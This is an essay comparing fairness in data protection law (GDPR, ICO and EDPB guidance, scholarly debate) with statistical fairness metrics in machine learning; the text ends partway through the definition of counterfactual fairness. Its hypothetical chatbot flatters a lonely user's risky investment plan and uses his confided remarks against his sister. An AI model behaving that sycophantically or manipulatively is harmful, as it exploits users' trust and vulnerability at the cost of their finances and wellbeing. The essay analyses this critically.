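# Fairness in data protection law and in machine learning research

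## Two meanings of fairness and the terms needed to compare them

Fairness has two established meanings when information about people is used automatically. In data protection law, it is an organisation's duty to process personal data fairly. Article 5(1)(a) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed this duty across the EU since 2018, and the United Kingdom keeps it in its own version of the law, the UK GDPR. Regulators interpret this legal fairness as respecting what people reasonably expect, not misleading them and not harming them without justification. In machine learning research, fairness is usually a measurement. A model has statistical fairness when a stated statistical relation holds between groups or individuals, for instance when a lender's model approves men and women at the same rate.

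The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates the two in its guidance on AI. According to the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the techniques that computer scientists call "algorithmic fairness" deal with the distribution of predictions and of the resources that follow from them. Fairness in data protection law is broader, and takes in the imbalance between people and the organisations that hold their data. (The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the Information Commissioner with a new body, the Information Commission; the guidance dates from before the change.)

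### Two cases

A credit-scoring example in that guidance shows the difference. A bank develops an AI system to calculate the credit risk of loan applicants and will use the result to approve or reject them. It trains the system on records of previous borrowers' occupation, income and age, and whether they repaid. During testing, the bank checks for gender bias and finds that the system tends to give women lower scores. An earlier version of the example, which survives in WiredGov's *Human bias and discrimination in AI systems*, adds that this leads to fewer approved loans for women.

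The other case is hypothetical. A man talks to a chatbot most evenings. The company that runs it offers a memory feature, which stores what he types and uses it in later conversations. Over some weeks he writes that he is miserable at work, that his sister thinks he is reckless with money and that he wishes somebody believed in him. Then he describes a plan to resign and put all his savings into a friend's business. The friend has no accounts to show him and wants the money by Friday. The chatbot replies that the plan is brave and that his sister has never understood him.

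In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former officials of US consumer protection agencies list financial harm and emotional dependence among the reported effects of over-agreeable chatbots. They also ask companies whether memory built up over many sessions makes harmful suggestions more likely.

A data protection lawyer would start with the questions in the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), asking whether applicants would reasonably expect the bank to use their data this way, whether the lower scores have adverse effects on women that the bank can justify, and whether the bank has misled anyone about how it decides. A machine learning researcher would ask for the test data, to compare the shares of women and men the model approves and to check whether, among people who did repay, it turns down women more often. The researcher would also ask how many women are in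 the training records.

In the chatbot case, the lawyer asks much the same questions as before. She asks whether the man knew that the company was storing his remarks about his sister, whether he would have expected the chatbot to use them to argue for a risky investment, and what the company knew about how such replies affect people in his state of mind. The researcher has more difficulty getting started, because one man's conversation contains no groups to compare. She could submit the same bad plan many times, varying the user's stated sex or age, and count how often the chatbot endorses it. She could also test whether two users with similar plans get similar answers. For either test, somebody must first decide which plans are bad. Researchers do test chatbots directly for over-agreement, but they do not usually classify that work as fairness research.

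### The vocabulary of data protection law

The basic legal terms come from Article 4 of the GDPR, which Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, publishes in full in *CHAPTER I*. Personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and that person is called the data subject. This wide definition covers both an applicant's income and the score that the bank attaches to her name. It also covers what the man typed about himself and his sister, so she is a data subject too, even if she has never opened the chatbot.

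Processing is any operation on personal data, including collection, storage, retrieval, use and erasure. Training a model on borrowers' records, scoring a new applicant and retrieving a stored remark are all processing. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, preferences or reliability. Credit scoring is a clear example.

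The controller is the organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing, and it is responsible for making the processing fair. A firm that handles data on a controller's behalf is a processor. The bank is a controller even if it bought its model from a supplier. The ICO advises such buyers to ask the supplier which demographic groups the training data covered and what bias has been found so far. In the chatbot case, the controller is the company that decides to store the man's messages and chooses what to use them for. The man has no such duties toward his sister because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity.

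The legal duty of fairness applies to the processing of personal data, so a model that involves none raises no question of legal fairness, however badly it performs. Inside Global Tech's *UK ICO Updates Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2023) also quotes the regulator's view that the law applies when an organisation uses a model on a person, even if that person's data was not used to train it.

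The EU is negotiating the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition. Talks with the European Parliament come next.

### Who enforces it, and the one-stop-shop

Article 51 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires each member state to have at least one independent public authority, called a supervisory authority, that monitors how organisations apply the law. Examples include Italy's Garante and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings these authorities together, issues guidelines and settles disputes between them.

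Online services usually operate in more than one country, and without a rule on which authority leads, a chatbot company might face a separate investigation in every member state over the same conduct. The GDPR addresses this with the one-stop-shop, which applies to cross-border processing. According to the EDPB's *How does cross-border cooperation work under the GDPR?*, processing is cross-border when it takes place in more than one country or substantially affects people in more than one. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2022 on the application of Article 60 GDPR* (2022), the authority in the country of the controller's main establishment then leads enforcement. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices makes the decisions about the processing and has the power to carry them out, that office counts instead.

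Suppose the chatbot company makes its decisions about data in Dublin and the man lives in Milan. He complains to the Garante, which remains his point of contact. The DPC, as lead authority, investigates, shares its findings and writes a draft decision. The Garante can raise a reasoned objection to the draft, as can any other authority whose residents the processing substantially affects. The authorities usually agree. If they do not, the matter may go to the EDPB for a binding decision, according to the EDPB's *Cooperation between authorities*, and the company deals only with the lead authority throughout.

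The lead authority does not always take precedence. Article 56(2), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 56 GDPR Competence of the lead supervisory authority*, lets any authority handle a case that concerns only an establishment in its own country or substantially affects people only there. Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *CJEU Ruling On The Competence Of A Non-lead Supervisory Authority* (2021) describes another exception, under which an authority that sees an urgent need to act can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months.

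For American AI companies, the most important limit on the one-stop-shop is where they make their decisions. Privacy World's *EDPB versus Ireland* (2024) reports an EDPB opinion that the one-stop-shop does not apply to a company that decides on the purposes and means of its processing outside the EU, because the company has no main establishment in the EU. Each national authority can then act on its own. If the company creates a main establishment in an EU country during a case, the pending proceedings move to that country's authority, according to a JD Supra summary of another EDPB opinion.

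Critics have long complained of delay. Matheson's *New Era for Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* describes slow complaint handling and differing national procedures. A new regulation introduces deadlines for draft decisions and a quicker route for simple complaints, but it covers only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, so every decision to date followed the older procedure. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules* sets out the regulation's history. The UK is outside this arrangement, and the ICO decides its cases alone.

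### Classifiers, groups and general-purpose models

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer to make predictions without writing out the rules. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a spam filter. People label many e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which features of a message go with which label. The resulting model is a classifier, which assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of classes. The bank's system can also be a classifier. It predicts repayment or default, usually by computing a score, and the bank lends to applicants who score above a threshold it chooses. The system can err by rejecting someone who would have repaid or by approving someone who will default.

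People choose the labels, and their choice can disadvantage some groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees and defines them as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition counts against them even where they do the job better. The bank's label, repayment, looks more objective, but the bank has it only for people it lent to, so it has no repayment record for the women it turned away.

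A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race or disability. Even if that characteristic is deleted from the data, a model can still infer it from other data. The ICO points out that where women more often work part-time, a model that uses working hours may end up discriminating by gender. Data protection law separately lists "special category" data that need extra protection. This list only partly overlaps with the protected characteristics. Ethnic origin is on both lists, but age is only a protected characteristic.

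The base rate is the share of a group that actually has a given property. If 90 of every 100 female borrowers repay, the base rate of repayment among them is 90%. The bank's test result is not reliable evidence that women repay less often. The ICO explains that if most of the training records belong to men, the model will fit the patterns that predict repayment for men and may score women too low, even when the women in the data repaid more often. The records may also reflect past prejudice. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that a British medical school in the 1980s trained a program on its past admissions decisions, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, much as the human selectors had.

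Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes general-purpose AI as technology that people can put to many different uses, such as producing text, images or audio. The language model behind a chatbot is a familiar example. An employer can use such a model as a classifier by having it sort job applications into two piles. In ordinary conversation, though, the model has no fixed set of classes, and nobody has a record of right answers to check for mistakes against.

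The chatbot case involves two harms that are easily confused. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. A leading suspected cause is training that rewards the answers people like. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. A chatbot that accepts a user's wrong date for a battle is sycophantic but probably not manipulative. The reply about the sister may be both, because it uses the loneliness the man had confided.

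### Three separate bodies of law

Data protection law governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Anti-discrimination law addresses unjustified disadvantage based on protected characteristics, in areas such as employment and services. Consumer law governs how traders treat consumers, including in advertising, sales practices and contract terms. In the UK, the ICO oversees data protection law, the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees the Equality Act 2010, and the Competition and Markets Authority oversees the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

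The same facts can lead to different results under equality law and data protection law. The bank's lower scores for women may be lawful under equality law if using the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. That would not settle whether the scores are fair under data protection law, and the ICO warns that compliance with one regime does not guarantee compliance with the other. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that most anti-discrimination statutes cover only protected characteristics, while AI systems can sort people into new classes that correlate with none of them. If the bank's model marked down everyone who applied after midnight, it might not breach equality law, but a data protection lawyer could still ask whether applicants expected it.

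Consumer law has its own meaning of fairness. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This prohibition mainly targets deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, which steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Despite the Act's title, traders would owe this duty to consumers whether or not they process personal data. Neither the Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on the proposal. It is unclear how much it would help the man with the chatbot. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) count AI agents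 among the matters on which the text still needs careful study.

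## What legal texts and legal scholars say fair processing requires

Fairness entered data protection law as a rule about how organisations collect information. In September 1980 the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted non-binding privacy principles drafted by a group of experts under the Australian judge Michael Kirby. Paragraph 7 of the OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) calls on organisations to obtain personal data "by lawful and fair means". In an explanatory memorandum, the experts gave examples of what they wanted to stop, such as hidden tape recorders and tricking people into supplying information. They thought people should generally know about the collection, but that insisting on consent would sometimes be impractical. They addressed unfair discrimination against data subjects separately,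 in a later paragraph directed at governments. The OECD (2013) kept the phrase "lawful and fair means" when it revised the guidelines.

A few months after the original guidelines, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a binding treaty that lawyers usually call Convention 108. Article 5 of the treaty (Council of Europe, *ETS 108*, 1981) requires organisations to process data fairly as well as obtain them fairly. This was a large extension, since a company can collect an address openly and then use it unfairly. But Article 5 does not explain what makes processing unfair. The Council modernised the treaty in 2018, and its *Explanatory Report to the Protocol amending the Convention* (2018) connects the treaty to personal autonomy, a careful balance between competing interests, and human dignity, which requires safeguards so that people do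 not become "mere objects" of processing.

The EU made fair processing part of a fundamental right. Article 8(2) of its Charter of Fundamental Rights requires organisations to process personal data fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires controllers to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner in relation to the data subject". The UK GDPR still has the same wording in its *Chapter II Principles*, although the neighbouring rule on purposes has changed.

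Article 4 of the GDPR defines 26 terms, but not fairness. Maynard and Harrington, in *It's just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle*, contrast this with the GDPR's treatment of lawfulness and transparency. Article 6 lists the circumstances in which processing is lawful, and Articles 12 to 14 set out what a controller must tell people, but no article does the same for fairness.

Some help comes from the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles. They have no legal force of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Three recitals in the *General Data Protection Regulation* bear directly on fairness:

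- Recital 39 requires all processing to be "lawful and fair", and then turns at once to what people should know about it.
- Under recital 60, fair and transparent processing means telling people that the processing exists and what it is for. If the controller profiles them, it must tell them that too, along with the consequences.
- Recital 71 deals with automated decisions such as the refusal of an online credit application. To be fair, a controller should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discriminatory effects.

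The first two fit the OECD experts' idea of fairness as openness. Recital 71 goes further by also covering errors, since a bank could explain its credit model perfectly even if the model made too many mistakes.

The German version of Article 5(1)(a) uses *Treu und Glauben*, the German civil law term for good faith, where the English has "fairly". According to Thomas Helbing's *Fairness (Article 5(1)(a) GDPR)*, the controller owes the data subject a general duty of consideration and must not abuse her trust or exploit her misconceptions. German commentators also speak of a "prohibition of surprise". All the EU's language versions are equally authentic, so the dictionary meaning of the English word "fair" may not be enough to interpret the provision.

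### The ICO's formula and the EDPB's fourteen elements

The legislation contains little detail on fairness, so regulators have supplied most of it. The ICO tells organisations to process personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect, and not to use it in ways that could have unjustified adverse effects on them. It adds that processing should not be misleading. The ICO's *How do we make sure our use of personal information is fair?*, which is about content moderation, repeats this guidance, so the regulator does not apply it only to AI.

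In the ICO's account, fairness covers both how an organisation processes data and the outcome, including distress and economic disadvantage. Having a lawful basis is not enough. A controller with valid consent may still be in breach, because under the ICO's *Principle (a): Lawfulness, fairness and transparency* one unfair aspect of the processing is sufficient. The ICO is reviewing its AI guidance after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the wording may change.

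The EU counterpart is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build the data protection principles into their systems from the start. To explain what this involves for fairness, the EDPB defines unfair processing as processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the data subject".

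The EDPB's earlier wording, quoted in PANELFIT's *GDPR provisions*, ruled out processing that was "detrimental, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading". Read literally, that would have made it unfair for a bank to refuse a loan to someone who plainly could not repay it. The final wording is "unjustifiably detrimental" and "unlawfully discriminatory", so the bank can justify the refusal. The EDPB added no such qualifier to "unexpected" or "misleading", which suggests that a controller cannot excuse a deception by pointing to its benefits.

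The EDPB then lists fourteen elements that a controller's design may include. Several concern what people know and choose. *Autonomy* means that people should have as much say as possible over the use of their data and the conditions of that use. *Expectation* means that processing should match what they reasonably expect. To be *truthful*, the controller must explain how it processes data and then do what it said. *No deception* requires it to present information and options neutrally, without manipulative language or design. In the EDPB's example, a search engine may ask users to agree to more data collection for advertising, but it must make "yes" and "no" equally visible and may not make refusing harder than agreeing.

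Others address the controller's stronger position. *Non-exploitation* forbids taking advantage of people's needs or vulnerabilities. Under *power balance*, the controller should avoid imbalances of power, or recognise and counter those it cannot avoid. *Consumer choice* is about lock-in. For example, a user who cannot move years of conversations to a rival chatbot may stay with one he no longer trusts. *No risk transfer* means a business should not pass its own risks on to the people whose data it holds.

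Under *interaction*, people must be able to reach the controller and exercise their rights. Under *respect rights*, the controller must not interfere with fundamental rights unless the law expressly justifies it. The *ethical* element means the controller should consider the wider impact on people's rights and dignity. The EDPB illustrates equal access to rights with a streaming service that gives premium subscribers faster customer support. The service may do that, but it must still answer a regular subscriber's request for a copy of her data without undue delay, and normally within a month.

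The remaining three matter most for systems like the bank's. *Non-discrimination* forbids unfair discrimination against data subjects. *Human intervention* requires qualified people who can uncover biases that a machine may create. Under *fair algorithms*, the controller should check regularly that its algorithms serve their purpose and adjust them when it finds bias. If the algorithms make predictions about people, the controller should also tell those people how the algorithms work. The EDPB does not name a statistical measure of bias, so the bank would have to choose one.

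Some of the fourteen elements of fairness listed in the EDPB's guidelines are concrete enough for an engineer to act on, such as the two equally visible buttons, but "ethical" is too vague. The list also mixes "must" with "should", and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

### Is fairness more than transparency?

Scholars disagree about whether the regulators are entitled to read so much into the word "fairly". They usually frame the dispute by separating procedural fairness, which concerns how a controller collects and handles data, from substantive fairness, which concerns how the processing affects people.

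Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, report that Eskens, in a 2016 master's thesis, and Wachter and Mittelstadt, in a 2019 article, treat fairness as little more than a proxy for transparency. By their account, these scholars reason that the GDPR does not define fairness and mentions it only alongside lawfulness or transparency. Eskens also argued that the phrase "fair processing" never occurs in the GDPR. Häuselmann and Custers answer that Article 5(1)(a) requires fair processing in slightly different words. Recital 45 does use the phrase, referring to "lawful and fair processing" without mentioning transparency alongside it.

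Clifford and Ausloos, in *Data Protection and the Role of Fairness* (2018), argue that fairness is distinct from the other principles. They divide it into procedural fairness and "fair balancing", which means weighing the controller's interests against the data subject's. The ICO recommends their article as further reading. Malgieri (2020) goes further. As Häuselmann and Custers summarise the position, fairness depends on effects, namely whether the controller has actually reduced the imbalances that make people vulnerable, whatever formal procedures it followed.

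Häuselmann and Custers want both kinds of fairness, and they give three arguments against the narrow reading. The first is that a controller can be completely open about using a discriminatory system without making the system's decisions any fairer. They also mention the allegation that Uber charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

Some of these examples are better than others. Discrimination on a protected ground is usually illegal anyway, so it could fail the requirement of lawful processing even if "fairly" only meant "openly". Another example, charging more for umbrellas on rainy days, need not involve personal data at all. The battery case is better. If the allegation is true, the company used a fact about one person's phone to judge how badly she needed a ride, and disclosing this in a privacy policy would hardly make it fair.

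Even so, a defender of the narrow reading can accept that such pricing is unfair and leave it to consumer law. To argue that an unfair result breaches Article 5(1)(a), Häuselmann and Custers rely on the EU Court of Justice's rule that, when a provision can be read in several ways, courts should prefer the reading that makes it effective.

Their next argument is that if "fairly" meant "transparently", Article 5(1)(a) would state the same requirement twice. The history of the text supports this. Convention 108 required fairness without using the word transparency, so a lawyer in 1981 could reasonably have taken fairness to mean mostly openness. The GDPR gave transparency its own word and its own articles, so fairness must either mean something else or add nothing. But legislators do sometimes repeat themselves, and recital 60 uses "fair and transparent" almost as a single expression. The argument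 shows that fairness has a separate meaning, but not what that meaning is.

The last argument is based on practice. In its binding decisions on Meta and TikTok, the EDPB treats fairness as an independent duty, and the Court of Justice has often looked for a "fair balance" that takes account of how sensitive the information is for the person concerned. The court cases are weak support, because the judges were mostly weighing one fundamental right against another, such as privacy against the public's access to information, rather than explaining the word "fairly". The EDPB's decisions are much more direct support, but courts can overrule them, and the regulators who made them gain power from a broad reading of fairness.

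Together, the arguments make it hard to maintain that fairness is only transparency, but a controller cannot learn from them what else it is. Häuselmann and Custers try to work that out by borrowing from areas of EU law where judges have more experience with unfairness.

| Element | Where they find it | What the controller should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Unfair Terms Directive | Are we dealing honestly and taking the other side's interests into account? |
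| No detrimental effects | Unfair Terms Directive | Is harm likely, and what have we done about it? |
| Autonomy | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Do we mislead or pressure people, or otherwise interfere with their own decisions? |
| No abuse of a dominant position or unequal power | Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Are we exploiting our stronger position? |
| Non-discrimination | Equality law, with support in competition and data protection law | Is the outcome likely to be discriminatory? |
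| Attention to vulnerability | Consumer, competition and data protection law | Is this person vulnerable, and have we allowed for it? |
| Accuracy | Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR | How wrong might the data be, and the conclusions we draw from them? |

Consumer law contributes the most. Under the Unfair Terms Directive, a contract term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects the average consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Courts already apply the tests in both directives, which is an advantage over a bare list of values.

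The element borrowed from competition law is less well supported. *The concept of fairness* (2017) had already tested the idea that the two fields share a notion of fairness, since both use the word. But Article 102 applies only to a company that dominates an identified market. Häuselmann and Custers extend the idea to any inequality of power, and they observe that almost every controller has more power than its data subjects, because it decides what data to collect, how long to keep it and whom to share it with. Extended this far, the element no longer distinguishes one controller from another. They also rely on a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice let competition authorities consider breaches of the GDPR, and infer that data protection authorities must be able to draw on competition law. The Court did treat dominance as relevant to whether consent is free, but that is narrower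 than making the whole concept part of fairness.

Häuselmann and Custers hope that the seven elements could draw red lines in a law that consists largely of balancing exercises, but most of the elements do not set such firm limits. They say that detrimental effects, for instance, are "not always prohibited", provided the controller has considered them. They also concede that ignoring the elements does not currently breach the GDPR, except for discrimination, which recital 71 mentions. This is hard to reconcile with their argument from practice. If the EDPB already enforces fairness as an independent duty and lists autonomy, exploitation and power among its elements, then a controller that ignores those elements is already taking a legal risk.

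### What makes an expectation reasonable

Both regulators rely on reasonable expectations, which could mean what people predict or what they are entitled to demand. A mother who has told her son to be home by ten may expect that of him and still expect him to turn up at midnight. A survey could measure reasonable expectations if data protection law is concerned with predictions, but it could not settle them if the law is concerned with entitlements, because they would then be a standard rather than a fact about people.

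Article 5(1)(a) does not mention expectations. Regulators have brought the idea in from other parts of the *General Data Protection Regulation*. Under Recital 50, expectations are relevant to whether a controller may reuse data for a new purpose. Under Recital 47, they are relevant to legitimate interests, a legal basis that allows processing without consent unless the data subject's interests outweigh the controller's. That assessment considers whether the data subject "can reasonably expect at the time and in the context of the ..." that such processing may take place, as well as her relationship with the controller.

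The relationship, the context and the timing are facts, but the law leaves regulators and courts to judge whether an expectation is reasonable in light of them. The test has to be partly a judgement because many people have no expectation about what happens to their data. A borrower who has never thought about credit scoring should not lose protection as a result, nor should one who assumes that every bank sells its customers' details. Reasonable expectation is therefore best read as a legal standard that a decision-maker applies to a particular setting. People's actual expectations are evidence of what is reasonable, sometimes strong evidence, but the decision-maker can find that people have come to expect too little.

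Judging fairness by what people expect can be circular, because companies can shape those expectations. The ICO acknowledges that what an organisation tells people can affect what they expect its system to do with their data. A controller could try to exploit this by disclosing an objectionable practice in detail and then arguing that nobody should be surprised by it. Common practice can also shape expectations without any announcement. If every chatbot company mines conversations for advertising, users will come to expect it, and the practice would count as fair by this test.

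The legal texts contain some protection against both. Recital 47 refers to what people reasonably expect when their data is collected, so a later notice cannot make unexpected processing count as expected. More important, meeting expectations is only one part of the regulators' tests. Under the ICO's formula, processing that everybody expects is still unfair if it has unjustified adverse effects, and under the EDPB's definition any one of the four defects makes processing unfair.

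Even so, the expectation test itself remains circular. If a practice does no clear harm and involves no lie, a controller that has trained its users to expect it may well avoid a finding of unfairness. Reading "expect" as "be entitled to" would close this gap, but someone would then have to decide what people are entitled to, and the phrase "reasonable expectations" does not specify this.

### The objection that fairness is too vague

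A company that breaches the fairness requirement in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR can face the regulation's higher tier of fines, up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The GDPR does not define fairness, so it is reasonable to ask whether a breach should carry such a penalty. Häuselmann (2024), in *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI*, argues that the unclear meaning of fairness also hurts the people it should protect, because it makes individuals less likely to sue and supervisory authorities less likely to enforce the duty. *Bots and AI related technologies*, research from the University of Helsinki, finds that interpretations of fairness have at best relied on implicit judgements and at worst been window-dressing.

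*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, describes notions like fairness as essentially contested, meaning that people may agree on them in the abstract and still disagree about what they require in practice. If that is right, better drafting would not resolve the disagreement.

Häuselmann and Custers reply that principles are open on purpose. The drafters of Convention 108 could not have written a rule about chatbots with memory, but a judge can apply their rule about fairness to one. This explains well why a legislator would choose a vague word, but it is less helpful to a company that has to decide now whether to release a product.

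They also reply that people often agree more easily on which outcomes are unfair than on which are fair. Consumer law uses this by prohibiting unfair terms and practices and blacklisting the worst. Data protection authorities could do the same, and the EDPB's search engine example is already close to an entry on such a blacklist.

*Bots and AI related technologies* offers a method for judging fairness, adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. One might ask, for example, whether people would accept a use of data if they did not know whether they would be the company or the customer. The method is meant to provide a framework for open discussion, so that a decision-maker has to give reasons. Two people could still apply it honestly and reach different answers.

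PANELFIT suggests that the GDPR as a whole spells out what fairness to data subjects means. That would give companies certainty. But if following the specific rules always made processing fair, the fairness requirement in Article 5(1)(a) would add nothing to them, and the ICO would be wrong to say that processing can have a lawful basis and still be unfair.

Secretly recording someone is clearly unfair, and the OECD experts gave that example in 1980. The vagueness of the fairness requirement matters most when a company has been reasonably open and the person is harmed anyway.

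### The remembering chatbot, step by step

The man who told a chatbot about his savings plan is one of these cases. Suppose the company clearly told him about its memory feature when he signed up, he left it switched on, and the company has a lawful basis for storing his messages. Storing them could still be unfair under the ICO's view.

He knew that the chatbot would remember things, but whether he could reasonably expect what followed depends on how it is described. He agreed to the company using past conversations to personalise replies. He probably did not have in mind its chatbot using a remark he made when he was low to dismiss his sister's doubts about his finances. Recital 47 favours the second, narrower description because it refers to the context in which he supplied the data, and he wrote about his sister while confiding in the chatbot, not while seeking investment advice. The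 company could reply that everyone knows chatbots flatter people. That is a serious answer if "expect" means what he could have predicted, but it is closer to an admission of unfairness if "expect" means what he was entitled to.

The sister, by contrast, is a data subject with no relationship to the company, and she had no reason to form any expectations.

**Deception.** The company told him the truth about storage. If it also advertised the chatbot as a source of honest advice while its own tests showed that it endorsed bad plans, it misled him about the service. It is less clear whether the reply itself can count as deception. The EDPB's "no deception" element covers information and options about data processing, which does not include a remark like "your sister has never understood you". However, the EDPB's general definition of fairness also covers processing that is misleading to the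 data subject. The chatbot processed his stored messages to generate that reply, which may have misled him about his sister and about the plan. A regulator could defend either reading, but the wider one would make every misleading personalised answer a potential data protection case.

**Adverse effect.** Losing one's savings is plainly adverse. The ICO counts economic disadvantage and distress, and Häuselmann and Custers would count exposure to a serious risk even if the friend's business turned out well. Causation is harder to show. Legal fairness concerns the processing of his data, so the company will argue that bad advice harmed him, not the memory feature. Submitting the same plan with the memory off would test this. If the chatbot praises it just as warmly, the stored remarks made little difference, and the case has to rest on the processing of the message in which he described the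 plan. If the praise is stronger or more persuasive with the memory on, the company's use of what he had confided contributed to the harm.

Häuselmann and Custers note that manipulation can be unintentional when it is embedded in the design of a technology. The EDPB's element of non-exploitation can therefore apply even if nobody at the company wanted to exploit his loneliness.

**Justification.** The company has a legitimate reason for the feature, since users dislike repeating themselves. It can also argue that he is an adult and that respecting his autonomy means not overruling his plans. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the EDPB's element of autonomy concerns his control over his data, and the company could avoid overruling him without telling him that his sister is wrong.

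Under the ICO's guidance, a company should consider whether the impact is proportionate and whether a less intrusive way would achieve the same purpose. There seem to be several less intrusive ways here. For example, the company could keep emotional disclosures out of conversations about money, or have the chatbot ask to see the friend's accounts before it offers an opinion. If the company knew about the problem and such a fix was cheap, it would struggle to justify the harm. If it did not know, a regulator would ask why not, because the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for high-risk processing is meant to identify such harms.

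On the narrow reading of fairness, the only question left would be whether the company advertised falsely, because it described the memory feature clearly and the man left it on.

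## What the mathematics of statistical fairness shows and how far it matches the law

The EDPB lets a bank choose its own measure of bias, and there are many to choose from. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, cite a survey that counts 91 definitions of fairness for classifiers alone. Most are variations on a few ideas, and some of the most appealing of these ideas cannot all hold in the same model, except in a few special cases.

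### Six criteria

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loan applications from two groups, a and b. Let G be an applicant's group. Let Y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would default, and let Ŷ be 1 if the model approves her and 0 if it rejects her. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the model approves an applicant from group a.

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

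P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

The moral idea behind this criterion is that groups should share in loans, jobs or university places in proportion to their numbers. People who favour it often distrust the records, since a low recorded repayment rate may result from earlier unfairness. The criterion's weakness is that it ignores who would repay. A bank could choose carefully among applicants from group a, approve the same share of group b by lottery, and still satisfy the criterion.

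*Equalised odds* compares people who would behave in the same way:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y is 1, the formula requires applicants who would repay to have the same chance of approval (the true positive rate) in both groups. When y is 0, it requires applicants who would default to have the same chance of approval (the false positive rate) in both groups. The idea is that nobody should face a higher risk of a mistake because of their group. A weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, covers only applicants who would repay.

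The ICO (2023) misstates the difference between equality of opportunity and equalised odds in an annex to its AI guidance. It says that equalised odds also requires good borrowers in each group to have the same chance of being wrongly predicted to default. But equality of opportunity already guarantees that, because a model that approves 90% of good borrowers in each group rejects 10% in each. The extra requirement is that bad borrowers in each group have the same chance of being wrongly approved.

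*Predictive parity* starts from the decision and looks at what follows:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

On this view, approved borrowers should be equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. If those from one group default more often, the bank seems to be holding that group to a lower standard.

*Calibration* applies the same idea to scores. If S is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, then for every score s:

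P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

A credit model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, whichever group they come from. A calibrated model can still discriminate crudely. Suppose 80% of group a and 60% of group b would repay, and the bank scores everyone in group a at 0.8 and everyone in group b at 0.6. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but if the bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.7, it accepts all of group a and none of group b.

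The remaining two criteria concern individuals. *Individual fairness* puts into mathematics the old principle of treating like cases alike:

|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

M(x) is the probability that the model approves an applicant with characteristics x, and d measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision. The more similar two applicants are, the closer their chances of approval must be. This requirement depends on how d is defined. Whoever defines it must decide, for example, whether two women with the same income are alike if one of them has just returned from three years of caring for a parent.

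*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's group make no difference to her result:

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

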